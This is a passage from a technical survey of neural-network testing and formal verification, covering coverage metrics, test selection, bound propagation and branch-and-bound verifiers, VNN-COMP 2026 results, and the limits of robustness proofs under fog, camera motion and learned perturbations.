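*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage-guided tools have found so many failures because of the other parts of their search. Adversarial examples are so common that a program looking for them will find them almost anywhere, whatever its coverage. DeepXplore, for example, looks for disagreements and inactive neurons at the same time, so the failures it finds can't show that targeting inactive neurons helped. To find out, a tester has to run the same search without the coverage term.

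### Coverage as a measure of diversity

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accept much of this criticism but defend the general idea. They argue that the older measures fail because they treat a neuron like a line of code. Neurons in a layer work together and have continuous outputs, so sorting each one into "active" or "inactive" discards most of the information. Images of a single class can be enough to reach the maximum score on the older measures.

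Their alternative, Neural Coverage or NLC, looks at how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons, it is

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|,$$

and the total is the sum over all layers. The covariance of two neurons is large if their outputs vary a lot and tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC closely tracks the diversity of a test suite for images and text, and that a fuzzer guided by it finds more varied errors.

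*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If a single neuron outputs $+10$ and $-10$ on two tests, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of $+5$ and $-5$ reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the first two tests.

Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by ignoring tests that don't increase the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of $\pm 5$ come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If the outputs of $\pm 10$ come first, it reaches 100 and the other two tests don't count. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test set 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't decide to stop when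 a suite reaches, say, 90% of it.

They also question the assumption that a more diverse suite, or one that reveals more faults, must have higher coverage. A suite made up only of rare, difficult cases might reveal many faults but leave most ordinary behavior untested. They recommend judging coverage measures by real faults or by faults that researchers plant. In one such experiment with 101 faulty versions of a network, an ordinary test set exposed 44 of them and a set of slightly altered images exposed 46, even though none of the alterations had changed the original network's answers.

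Developers could apply the same idea directly to a test suite. For example, they might train one copy of a network without night images and see whether the suite reveals the difference. This would measure the suite's value better than a count of active neurons, at least for the kinds of fault that developers thought to plant.

Coverage does somewhat better as a measure of variety. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They altered texts and separated the alterations that caused an error from those that were harmless noise. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, so coverage rose mainly because a text was new, not because the model got it wrong. But coverage went up with the variety of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations, and with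 the balance between classes in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the generation of tests produced slightly more errors. (The paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.)

Low coverage can be a useful sign that a suite is repetitive, provided the tester has first removed the invalid tests, but high coverage is no reason to stop testing.

### Choosing which inputs to label

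Developers often have plenty of inputs already, such as a month of recordings from cars, but can afford to label only a few. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label. Their 1,640 scenarios covered 13 networks for images, text and Android apps, with 50 to 200 inputs chosen at a time. The inputs came either from the original test data or from collections with one of five kinds of shift, including damaged images, data from later years and changed proportions of the labels.

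For classification, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was best at exposing errors. It picks inputs whose internal representations are unusual compared with those of the training examples. The selected suites averaged 125 inputs, and the network got about 105 of them wrong. The methods ranked similarly across kinds of shift, which helps because developers rarely know in advance which kind they will face.

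For networks that predict steering angles, choosing inputs to maximize neuron coverage was among the best ways of exposing errors in six of eight settings. It may have done better than its critics would expect because it was used to select existing images rather than to steer a generator toward unnatural ones. On text, it did far worse than random choice. For a transformer that classified movie reviews, suites chosen by neuron coverage contained 0.25 errors on average, compared with 18 for randomly chosen suites.

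Many errors can share a few causes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained networks on most of the errors from one cluster. For digits, accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster but by only 21 on the other clusters, so the clusters seem to correspond to somewhat separate problems.

Counting clusters of errors instead of individual errors can reverse the ranking of selection methods. On the movie reviews, DSA found about 119 errors in 2.5 clusters on average, while random choice found 18 errors in 3.75 clusters. A method that combined uncertain familiar reviews with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found 31 errors in 7.5 clusters. This combined method is a better choice than DSA for a developer who wants to learn about as many different problems as possible.

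Inputs that cause errors also don't always make good training data. Retraining on the inputs that DSA selected lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points on average. Selecting inputs with a finer version of neuron coverage, which tracks sections of each neuron's output range, gave the largest average gain for classification, 4.37 points.

### Finding faults and estimating accuracy

The suites that were best at exposing errors gave very inaccurate estimates of accuracy. One of the digit classifiers was right on 98.68% of its test set but only about 48% of the inputs in suites selected with DSA. Over all 22 classification settings, DSA's estimates were off by an average of 73.07 percentage points, compared with 1.97 for random selection. Random selection was also more accurate, on average, than the four methods designed specifically for estimating accuracy.

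No improvement to DSA could fix this, because the bias comes from the very thing that makes it good at finding faults. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the network gets input $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that the tester selects $x$. The error rate in a large selected suite is about $\mathbb{E}[s\,e]/\mathbb{E}[s]$. Its difference from the true error rate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,e]}{\mathbb{E}[s]} - \mathbb{E}[e] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)}{\mathbb{E}[s]}.$$

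A method finds faults efficiently if it selects wrong answers more often than right ones, so that the covariance between selection and error is positive. The better it is at this, the more it overestimates the error rate. The estimate is unbiased only if the method's choices are uncorrelated with the errors, and then it finds errors no better than chance.

Testers can get some of both if they record how they chose their tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 10,000 production images, an error rate of 2%. A score marks 1,000 of the images as suspicious, including 150 of the 200 that the network gets wrong. The developers can label 200 images.

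| Images labeled | Errors found, on average | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 4 | 2%, typically off by 1 point |
| 200 suspicious ones | 30 | 15% |
| 100 suspicious and 100 others, weighted | 16 | 2%, typically off by 0.8 points |

In the last row, the developers calculate the error rate separately for each group and weight it by the group's share of all images: $0.1 \times 15\% + 0.9 \times 0.56\% \approx 2\%$. They find four times as many errors as with a random choice, and the estimate is slightly more precise. Uesato and colleagues' correction for rare falls and crashes works on the same principle. This weighting requires every image to have a known chance of selection. DSA takes only the highest-ranked inputs, so the others have no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct the estimate.

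Generated tests have the same problem, but worse, because nobody knows how likely each one is to occur in production. If a network fails 30% of the tests in a generated suite, its error rate in production could be 0.1% or 50%. Even randomly chosen tests can estimate that rate only if they are drawn from recent production data.

An accuracy estimate also has a clear stopping point. The developers decide how large a margin of error they can accept, and this determines how many random inputs they have to label. A search for faults has no such target, but clusters of failures can roughly indicate when it has stopped being productive. A statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next failure belongs to a new cluster as the number of clusters seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures. If 200 failures fall into 14 clusters and six of those contain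 a single failure, the chance is about $6/200 = 3\%$. The developers would then have to examine about 33 more failures to expect one new kind. The estimate applies only if they continue the same search. A generator that only changes the lighting may stop producing new kinds of failure without ever producing a snowy sign.

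## What a robustness proof establishes

A robustness proof rules out every failure in one stated set of inputs. When a search for failures stops finding new ones, some may still remain.

### The property and the verifier

Let $x^*$ be an input whose correct class is $c$, and let $f_j(x)$ be the network's score for class $j$ on input $x$. The network is locally robust at $x^*$ with radius $\epsilon$ if

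$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } |x_i - x^*_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

This is the pixel specification from earlier, written in terms of scores. It is local because it covers only inputs near one given input. Nobody could check it by running the network on every altered image, because there are too many. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image may move by up to two steps, there are more than $10^{100{,}000}$ of them.

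A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". With "violated" it should also return a counterexample, which is an input in the specified set that breaks the property. A sound verifier never returns "holds" for a false property. A complete verifier can prove every true property, given enough time. Neither guarantee is enough on its own, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete.

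### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer, and checks whether the final range rules out a wrong answer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.05.$$

$y$ is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one, so the answer is right if $y$ is above 0. The original input $(1.0, 0.5)$ gives $y = 0.55$. The method finds the lowest possible value of $x_1 - x_2$ by subtracting the largest $x_2$ from the smallest $x_1$, and it handles the other steps similarly.

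| Quantity | Range for radius 0.1 | Range for radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| $h_1$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ | −0.7 to −0.3 | −1.1 to 0.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| $y$ | 0.35 to 0.75 | −0.05 to 1.15 |

With radius 0.1, $y$ can't fall below 0.35, which proves the property. With radius 0.3, the lower bound is −0.05, so the result is "unknown".

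The property is true for radius 0.3, where the actual minimum of $y$ is 0.05. The bound of −0.05 comes from combining $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 0.1$, and no single input produces both. For $h_1$ to be 0, $x_1$ can't exceed $x_2$, so neither input is above 0.8 and their sum is at most 1.6, but $h_2$ is 0.1 only when the sum is 2.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, although they depend on the same inputs.

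This greatly reduces what can be proved, even in such a small network. Intervals alone prove the property only for radii below 0.275, although it is true for any radius below 0.525. It is false for larger radii. With radius 0.6, for example, the set includes the input $(1.1, 1.1)$, which gives $y = -0.15$.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can resolve the "unknown" result at radius 0.3 by splitting the set in two, according to whether $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. Where the sum is at most 2, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at least 0.05.

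If the sum exceeds 2, plain intervals over the old ranges would give −0.05 again, so the verifier first uses this condition to narrow the ranges. Since $x_2$ is at most 0.8, $x_1$ must be above 1.2, and since $x_1$ is at most 1.3, $x_2$ must be above 0.7. Now $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.4 and $h_2$ is at most 0.1, so $y$ is at least 0.35. The property holds in both halves and therefore in the whole set.

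In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the network's output over a region, splits the region if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. Many verifiers also run attacks to look for a counterexample. The process stops when the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample. For a ReLU network, it can always be made to end, because a neuron that stays on or stays off throughout a region is linear there. Once this is true of every neuron, the whole network is linear in that region and the verifier can calculate the output's exact minimum.

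The best way to split a verification problem depends on the network. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input ranges for small problems and the neuron states for larger ReLU networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They also describe a step called Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a region that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the rest. Clip-and-Verify cut the running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

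### Linear bounds

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron with linear formulas instead of fixed numbers, so it keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose the sum $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A lower bound on $y$ needs a lower bound on $h_1$ and an upper bound on $h_2$. With radius 0.3, inserting both gives

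$$y \;\ge\; \alpha (x_1 - x_2) - \frac{x_1 + x_2 - 0.9}{12} + 0.05.$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the two input ranges is easy to find and depends on $\alpha$. It is −0.1 for $\alpha = 1$, −0.05 for $\alpha = 0$ and about −0.008 for $\alpha = 1/12$, the best choice. Even the best slope is therefore not quite enough for a proof in this example. The "α" in the tool's name refers to its search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

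After the split, linear bounds succeed without narrower ranges. In the half where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2, $h_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ exactly. With $\alpha = 1$, the $x_1$ terms cancel and leave $y \ge 2.05 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.45. The "β" refers to a way of including each split's condition in the bound itself, which helps when a split leaves other neurons unsettled.

### Why exact verification is hard

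Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons can produce up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that any one combination is easy to check, because the network becomes linear and linear programming can decide whether that case contains a counterexample. The search for a counterexample is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

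The search is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One way to prove this is to turn a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", where each variable is true or false, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, represents each clause of a 3-SAT formula with four ReLUs. Three add 1/3 to the output for each true part of the clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true part after the first. A satisfied clause therefore adds 1/3, and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of 0s and 1s. With $m$ clauses, the output can reach $m/3$ only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier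 that could always quickly determine whether the output stays below $m/3$ would solve 3-SAT quickly.

The early proofs that verification is NP-complete contained flaws, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired without changing the conclusion. Simplifying the network doesn't remove the difficulty. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a property is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification remains NP-complete with only four neurons per layer.

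In practice, NP-completeness means that nobody should expect a verifier to be fast on every network, but a particular network can still be easy to verify. With radius 0.1, the example above needed no splits because $h_1$ was always on and $h_2$ always off.

Soltanalian shows that the hard cases for verification don't depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Even with random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The starting networks in the proof are artificial, so the result doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

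Recent work on 3-SAT does change one part of the usual account. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) said that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that take

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. That is still far more than polynomial time, and the NP-completeness of verification never depended on ETH.

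But Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) did rely on ETH in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and up to $n$ neurons in each hidden layer has at most about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces, and they argued that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method. The refutation of ETH has removed the basis for this argument. However, Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis, so the refutation does not suggest that verification will soon become easy.

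OpenAI's proof also gives today's verifiers no practical speed-up. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, its guaranteed running time beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits (Dias and Lima, 2026, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*).

### What verifiers solved in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescaled the points so that each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track was worth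 up to 100.

α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, came first with 2,344 points, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck followed with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck was new, and two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The fifth-placed tool, NNV, was far behind with 1,150.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This total is flattering, because almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks for classifying sentences. Results for individual benchmarks vary much more.

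| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
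| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

For the two sets of small photographs and the transformers, the benchmark designers left out images that a basic linear-bound method could prove robust, so the shares for these three understate how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on ordinary images. The traffic-sign networks have weights restricted to +1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

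The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 problems. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons that could be either active or inactive, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes. For the transformers, all 3,072 input values could change and the limit was 100 seconds. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds.

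Training also affects how often a verifier times out, even when the network's design stays the same. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of several networks and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. For one design, it timed out on 14.3% of images when the network was trained to resist changes of 2/255, but on only 1.3% when the network was trained for 8/255.

The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, with ten classes to choose from. The proofs covered changes of 1/255 per pixel value. They show that verifiers can handle small transformers, but they are little evidence that the same methods would work on the much larger ones in commercial use.

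SuperSimple, an entry that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting, gives an idea of what splitting adds. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. For networks that detect malware, though, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN did, so a developer with an easy problem may not need a more elaborate tool.

Some of the claimed proofs deserve caution. The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties were true, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The competition can't confirm this. The benchmark designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false claim would probably go undetected. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

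Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for the worst outputs and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The method answered all 60 problems correctly in one benchmark but got two of 21 wrong in another. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. (The scoring doesn't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.)

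### Properties of a whole operating region

A specification doesn't have to start from a single example. The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 neurons in six layers. Its five outputs each score one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

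One of the benchmark's ten properties applies whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit, so that this advice never scores as a very bad choice. Engineers can write such a rule from their knowledge of flying, without labeled examples, and a proof covers every combination of inputs to which the rule applies.

The researchers who introduced these properties needed from seconds to days to check each one, and some of their runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Having only five inputs helps, because halving the range of each creates only 32 smaller regions. Halving the range of every value in a large photograph would create $2^{150{,}528}$ regions.

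Another benchmark, cersyve, covers all the states of a simple control system within fixed limits. Its networks include a model of how the system moves. The verifier has to determine whether the states a network marks as safe meet the safety constraints and whether a system that starts in those states always stays in them. Three tools solved all 12 problems and found that the properties held in six.

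Describing a whole operating region is much harder for images, because nobody can say which pixel values make up "all roads with a pedestrian". One benchmark partly addresses this by attaching a generative model to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generative model slants a digit by an amount that depends on a few numbers, and the verifier checks a range of those numbers instead of a range for each pixel. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Each proof still applies to a single original digit and covers only the slanted versions that the generative model can produce.

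## Where a robustness proof stops applying

A robustness proof can be correct and still not cover what a network does in production. A new input may be far from every input the developers proved anything about, or it may differ from one of them by fog rather than faint noise. The network's answer may be stable but wrong. The deployed program also rounds its numbers, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Researchers have worked on all of these problems, with uneven success.

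### Inputs that nobody has collected yet

Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that nobody can list in advance all the inputs near which a network's answer should stay the same. Developers therefore prove robustness around the inputs they have, usually held-out images. With a radius of 2/255, such a proof will hardly ever cover a new photograph. If a camera takes a second picture of the same sloth a moment later, sensor noise or a slight movement will almost certainly change at least one of the 150,528 values by more than two steps, which is enough to put the picture outside the perturbation set.

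Developers can still estimate how often a network will be both correct and provably stable on new inputs. Suppose it classifies 600 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, and its answer provably stays the same within a small region around each of those 600. Its certified accuracy is 60%, so about 60% of new images from the same distribution, give or take three percentage points, should also be classified correctly and provably stably. Like held-out accuracy, this estimate may not hold if production images come from another distribution, though the 600 proofs remain true.

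Engineers can prove that a network has certain properties over a whole region of inputs, as they do for the ACAS Xu networks. The proof covers even aircraft encounters that nobody has recorded, as long as they fall within the limits the engineers specified.

Another option is to repeat the verification whenever the conditions or the network change. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) makes this up to 100 times faster by tolerating small changes and reusing results from the previous run. But a person or a program still has to detect that conditions have changed and express the change as a new specification.

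A system could also run a verifier on each production input as it arrives, so that nobody has to foresee the input. But the new input has no label, so the proof can show only that the network's answer is stable.

### Fog and camera movement

Goodfellow and Papernot called the usual small perturbation sets "somewhat arbitrary". The full set of images that should get the same answer is larger and has a less regular shape.

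Take a simple imitation of fog that replaces 30% of each pixel's brightness with a light gray of 0.8:

$$x'_i = 0.7\,x_i + 0.3 \times 0.8.$$

A black pixel rises from 0 to 0.24, or about 61 of the 255 steps, while the image proofs in the previous section mostly covered changes of one to eight steps. Enlarging the radius to 0.24 doesn't help, because the perturbation set of any image with all values between 0.3 and 0.7 would then include a blank image with the value 0.5 everywhere. If two such images belong to different classes, the network can't give the blank image both labels, so at least one of the two robustness properties must be false.

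Even a small radius is too large for some images. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for a digit classifier within a radius of 0.03. By their manual count, 79 of 695 were not real errors. One image labeled 0 already looked somewhat like a 6, and after the change a person could reasonably have called it a 6.

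The foggy images form a much smaller set than the ball that contains them. If the density $t$ runs from 0 to 0.3, they all lie on the line

$$x'(t) = (1-t)\,x + 0.8\,t.$$

A verifier can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and treat $t$ as the only input, so it has one range to split instead of 150,528. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, by Duong, Le and colleagues, uses this approach for filters and other changes that affect many input values in a coordinated way. Their tool, VeriS, turns the change into a small network, joins it to the original and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. On 5,508 problems with images, audio and healthcare data, VeriS verified 78% of the specifications.

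Rotation also has only one free number, the angle, but each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. A pixel near the edge of a sign may go from black to white to gray as the picture turns. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses such curves between straight lines, which a verifier can handle, and does the same for translation, scaling and shearing. The method samples the curve, fits lines to the samples, and moves the lines outward far enough to enclose the curve between samples too. For example, if a pixel can't change by more than 0.2 per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, its value between two samples can exceed the higher sample by at most $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$.

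*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extended the method to a moving camera. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, a formula called a homography maps every point in the new picture to its position in the old one. Durand, Gariel and colleagues tried the method on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of images for which they could prove that the network's correct answer stayed the same.

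| Camera movement, up to 5 degrees | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll only rotates the picture, and developers often include rotated pictures in training. The zeros for traffic signs are partly due to the verifier reaching its time limit on 178 problems with those networks.

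Durand and colleagues also tested a network that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimeters and 1% for rotations of one degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 meters per second covers 10 centimeters in less than two milliseconds. The network may still be correct on the remaining images, because the bounds on the pixels may be too loose for a proof. The developers also hadn't trained this network for robustness.

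These proofs assume that the same camera takes both pictures, so they don't cover a new camera. They also assume that the camera's lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view as it moves. A turning camera brings things into view that the original photograph doesn't show, and someone has to decide how to fill the gap. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the small photographs when they filled the gap with black and 42% of the same photographs, with the same network, when they filled it with a mirror image of the picture.

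### Perturbation sets learned from data

Nobody has a formula for snow on a road sign or for the way another hospital stains its tissue. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning such changes from pairs of pictures, each showing the same scene with and without the change. They train a generator $g$ that takes a clean image $x$ and a short code $z$ and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is everything the generator can make from codes up to a certain size:

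$$S(x) = \{\,g(z, x) : \|z\| \le r\,\}.$$

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, joined such generators to small classifiers and verified each pair as one network. For each kind of change, they used 100 correctly classified images and allowed 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images they obtained a proof for.

| Change | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
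|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog, small photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Shear (slanting), handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Accuracy on generated images did not predict these results well. Two networks classified 78.7% and 79.5% of slanted digits correctly, but Wu and colleagues could certify the first on only 37.0% of its images at $r = 0.1$ and the second on 73.8%. Training on generated images raised the certified share from 62.4% for an ordinary network to 86.6%.

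Let $T(x)$ be the set of photographs that real fog could produce of a scene. If the generator misses one of these, so that it is in $T(x)$ but not in $S(x)$, the proof doesn't cover it, however powerful the verifier is. The verifier also can't return it as a counterexample, which makes this omission more dangerous than the opposite mistake, an image in $S(x)$ that no fog would produce. That mistake may lead to a pointless counterexample, but Wu and colleagues note that a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

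Wong and Kolter measured how closely their generators could reproduce altered images. Given a real pair of original and altered images, they searched for the code that brought the generated image closest to the altered one. The average remaining error was 0.005 for small photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise. If this is a mean squared error on values from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$, or 18 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Covering this difference by also proving stability in a ball around every generated image would require a radius more than twice 8/255, which is already large for photographs.

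The measurement also applies only to the kinds of change that someone has collected examples of. Wu and colleagues made their fog with a program, so even a perfect generator would have reproduced only simulated fog. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists its slanted-digit problems under real-world distribution shifts, although the shift is again a simple geometric change. Real pairs are sometimes available, such as the photographs Wong and Kolter used of the same scenes under different lighting. A hospital can also scan one slide on two machines, but it can't collect such pairs for a machine that a future customer has yet to buy.

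Generators can also replace the camera in proofs about moving vehicles. A controller that steers by camera changes what the camera sees next, so a proof that the vehicle stays on course needs a model of the view from every position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a generator that can produce many views of the same position, unlike an earlier model that produced only one and therefore left out changes in the surroundings. The guarantee holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the generator reproduces what the vehicle's camera would see.

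In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to make that condition part of the guarantee. They describe the system with ranges of probabilities instead of fixed ones, and combine the proof with validation of the perception model, so that the guarantee adapts to unfamiliar conditions. Adapting it still requires collecting data from those conditions.

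### Stable answers that are wrong

A network that misreads a snowy road sign may misread it in the same way throughout the perturbation set. A verifier running in production would then certify the wrong answer as robust. Certificates may still be useful in production, depending on how often wrong answers are stable.

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues studied this in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), using small networks that recognize ten kinds of German traffic sign. On ordinary test images, accepting only answers certified as stable within a small radius reduced errors from about 8% to 2% of all images, and correct answers from about 90% to 80%. A system that passed uncertified images to a person would decide about 82% of the images itself and get about 2.4% of those wrong.

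The benefit shrank as the images changed. For the most robust network, a correctly classified sign had a larger certified radius than a misclassified one in 87.7% of comparisons. This fell to 77.2% after random rotations of up to 30 degrees. After rescaling by random factors between 0.1 and 1, it was 54.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the network's accuracy was 38.6%. Certificates therefore gave little warning of errors under the conditions where errors were most common.

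Franco and colleagues also proved that certificates become easy to obtain far enough from the training data. An input that moves outward from zero in a fixed direction eventually enters a linear region of a ReLU network and never leaves it. In that region every class's score changes at a constant rate, so in almost every direction one class's lead over the others keeps growing. A larger lead takes a larger change to the input to overturn, so the certified radius grows in proportion to the input's distance from zero.

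The small network from the previous section shows the effect:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + 0.05.$$

Suppose both inputs were between 0 and 1 in the training data. Where both neurons are on, $y$ equals $2.05 - 2x_2$, so the answer changes only when $x_2$ crosses 1.025.

| Input | $y$ | Answer is stable for any radius below |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.525 |
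| (100, 0) | 2.05 | 1.025 |
| (100, −50) | 102.05 | 51.025 |
| (100, 50) | −97.95 | 48.975 |

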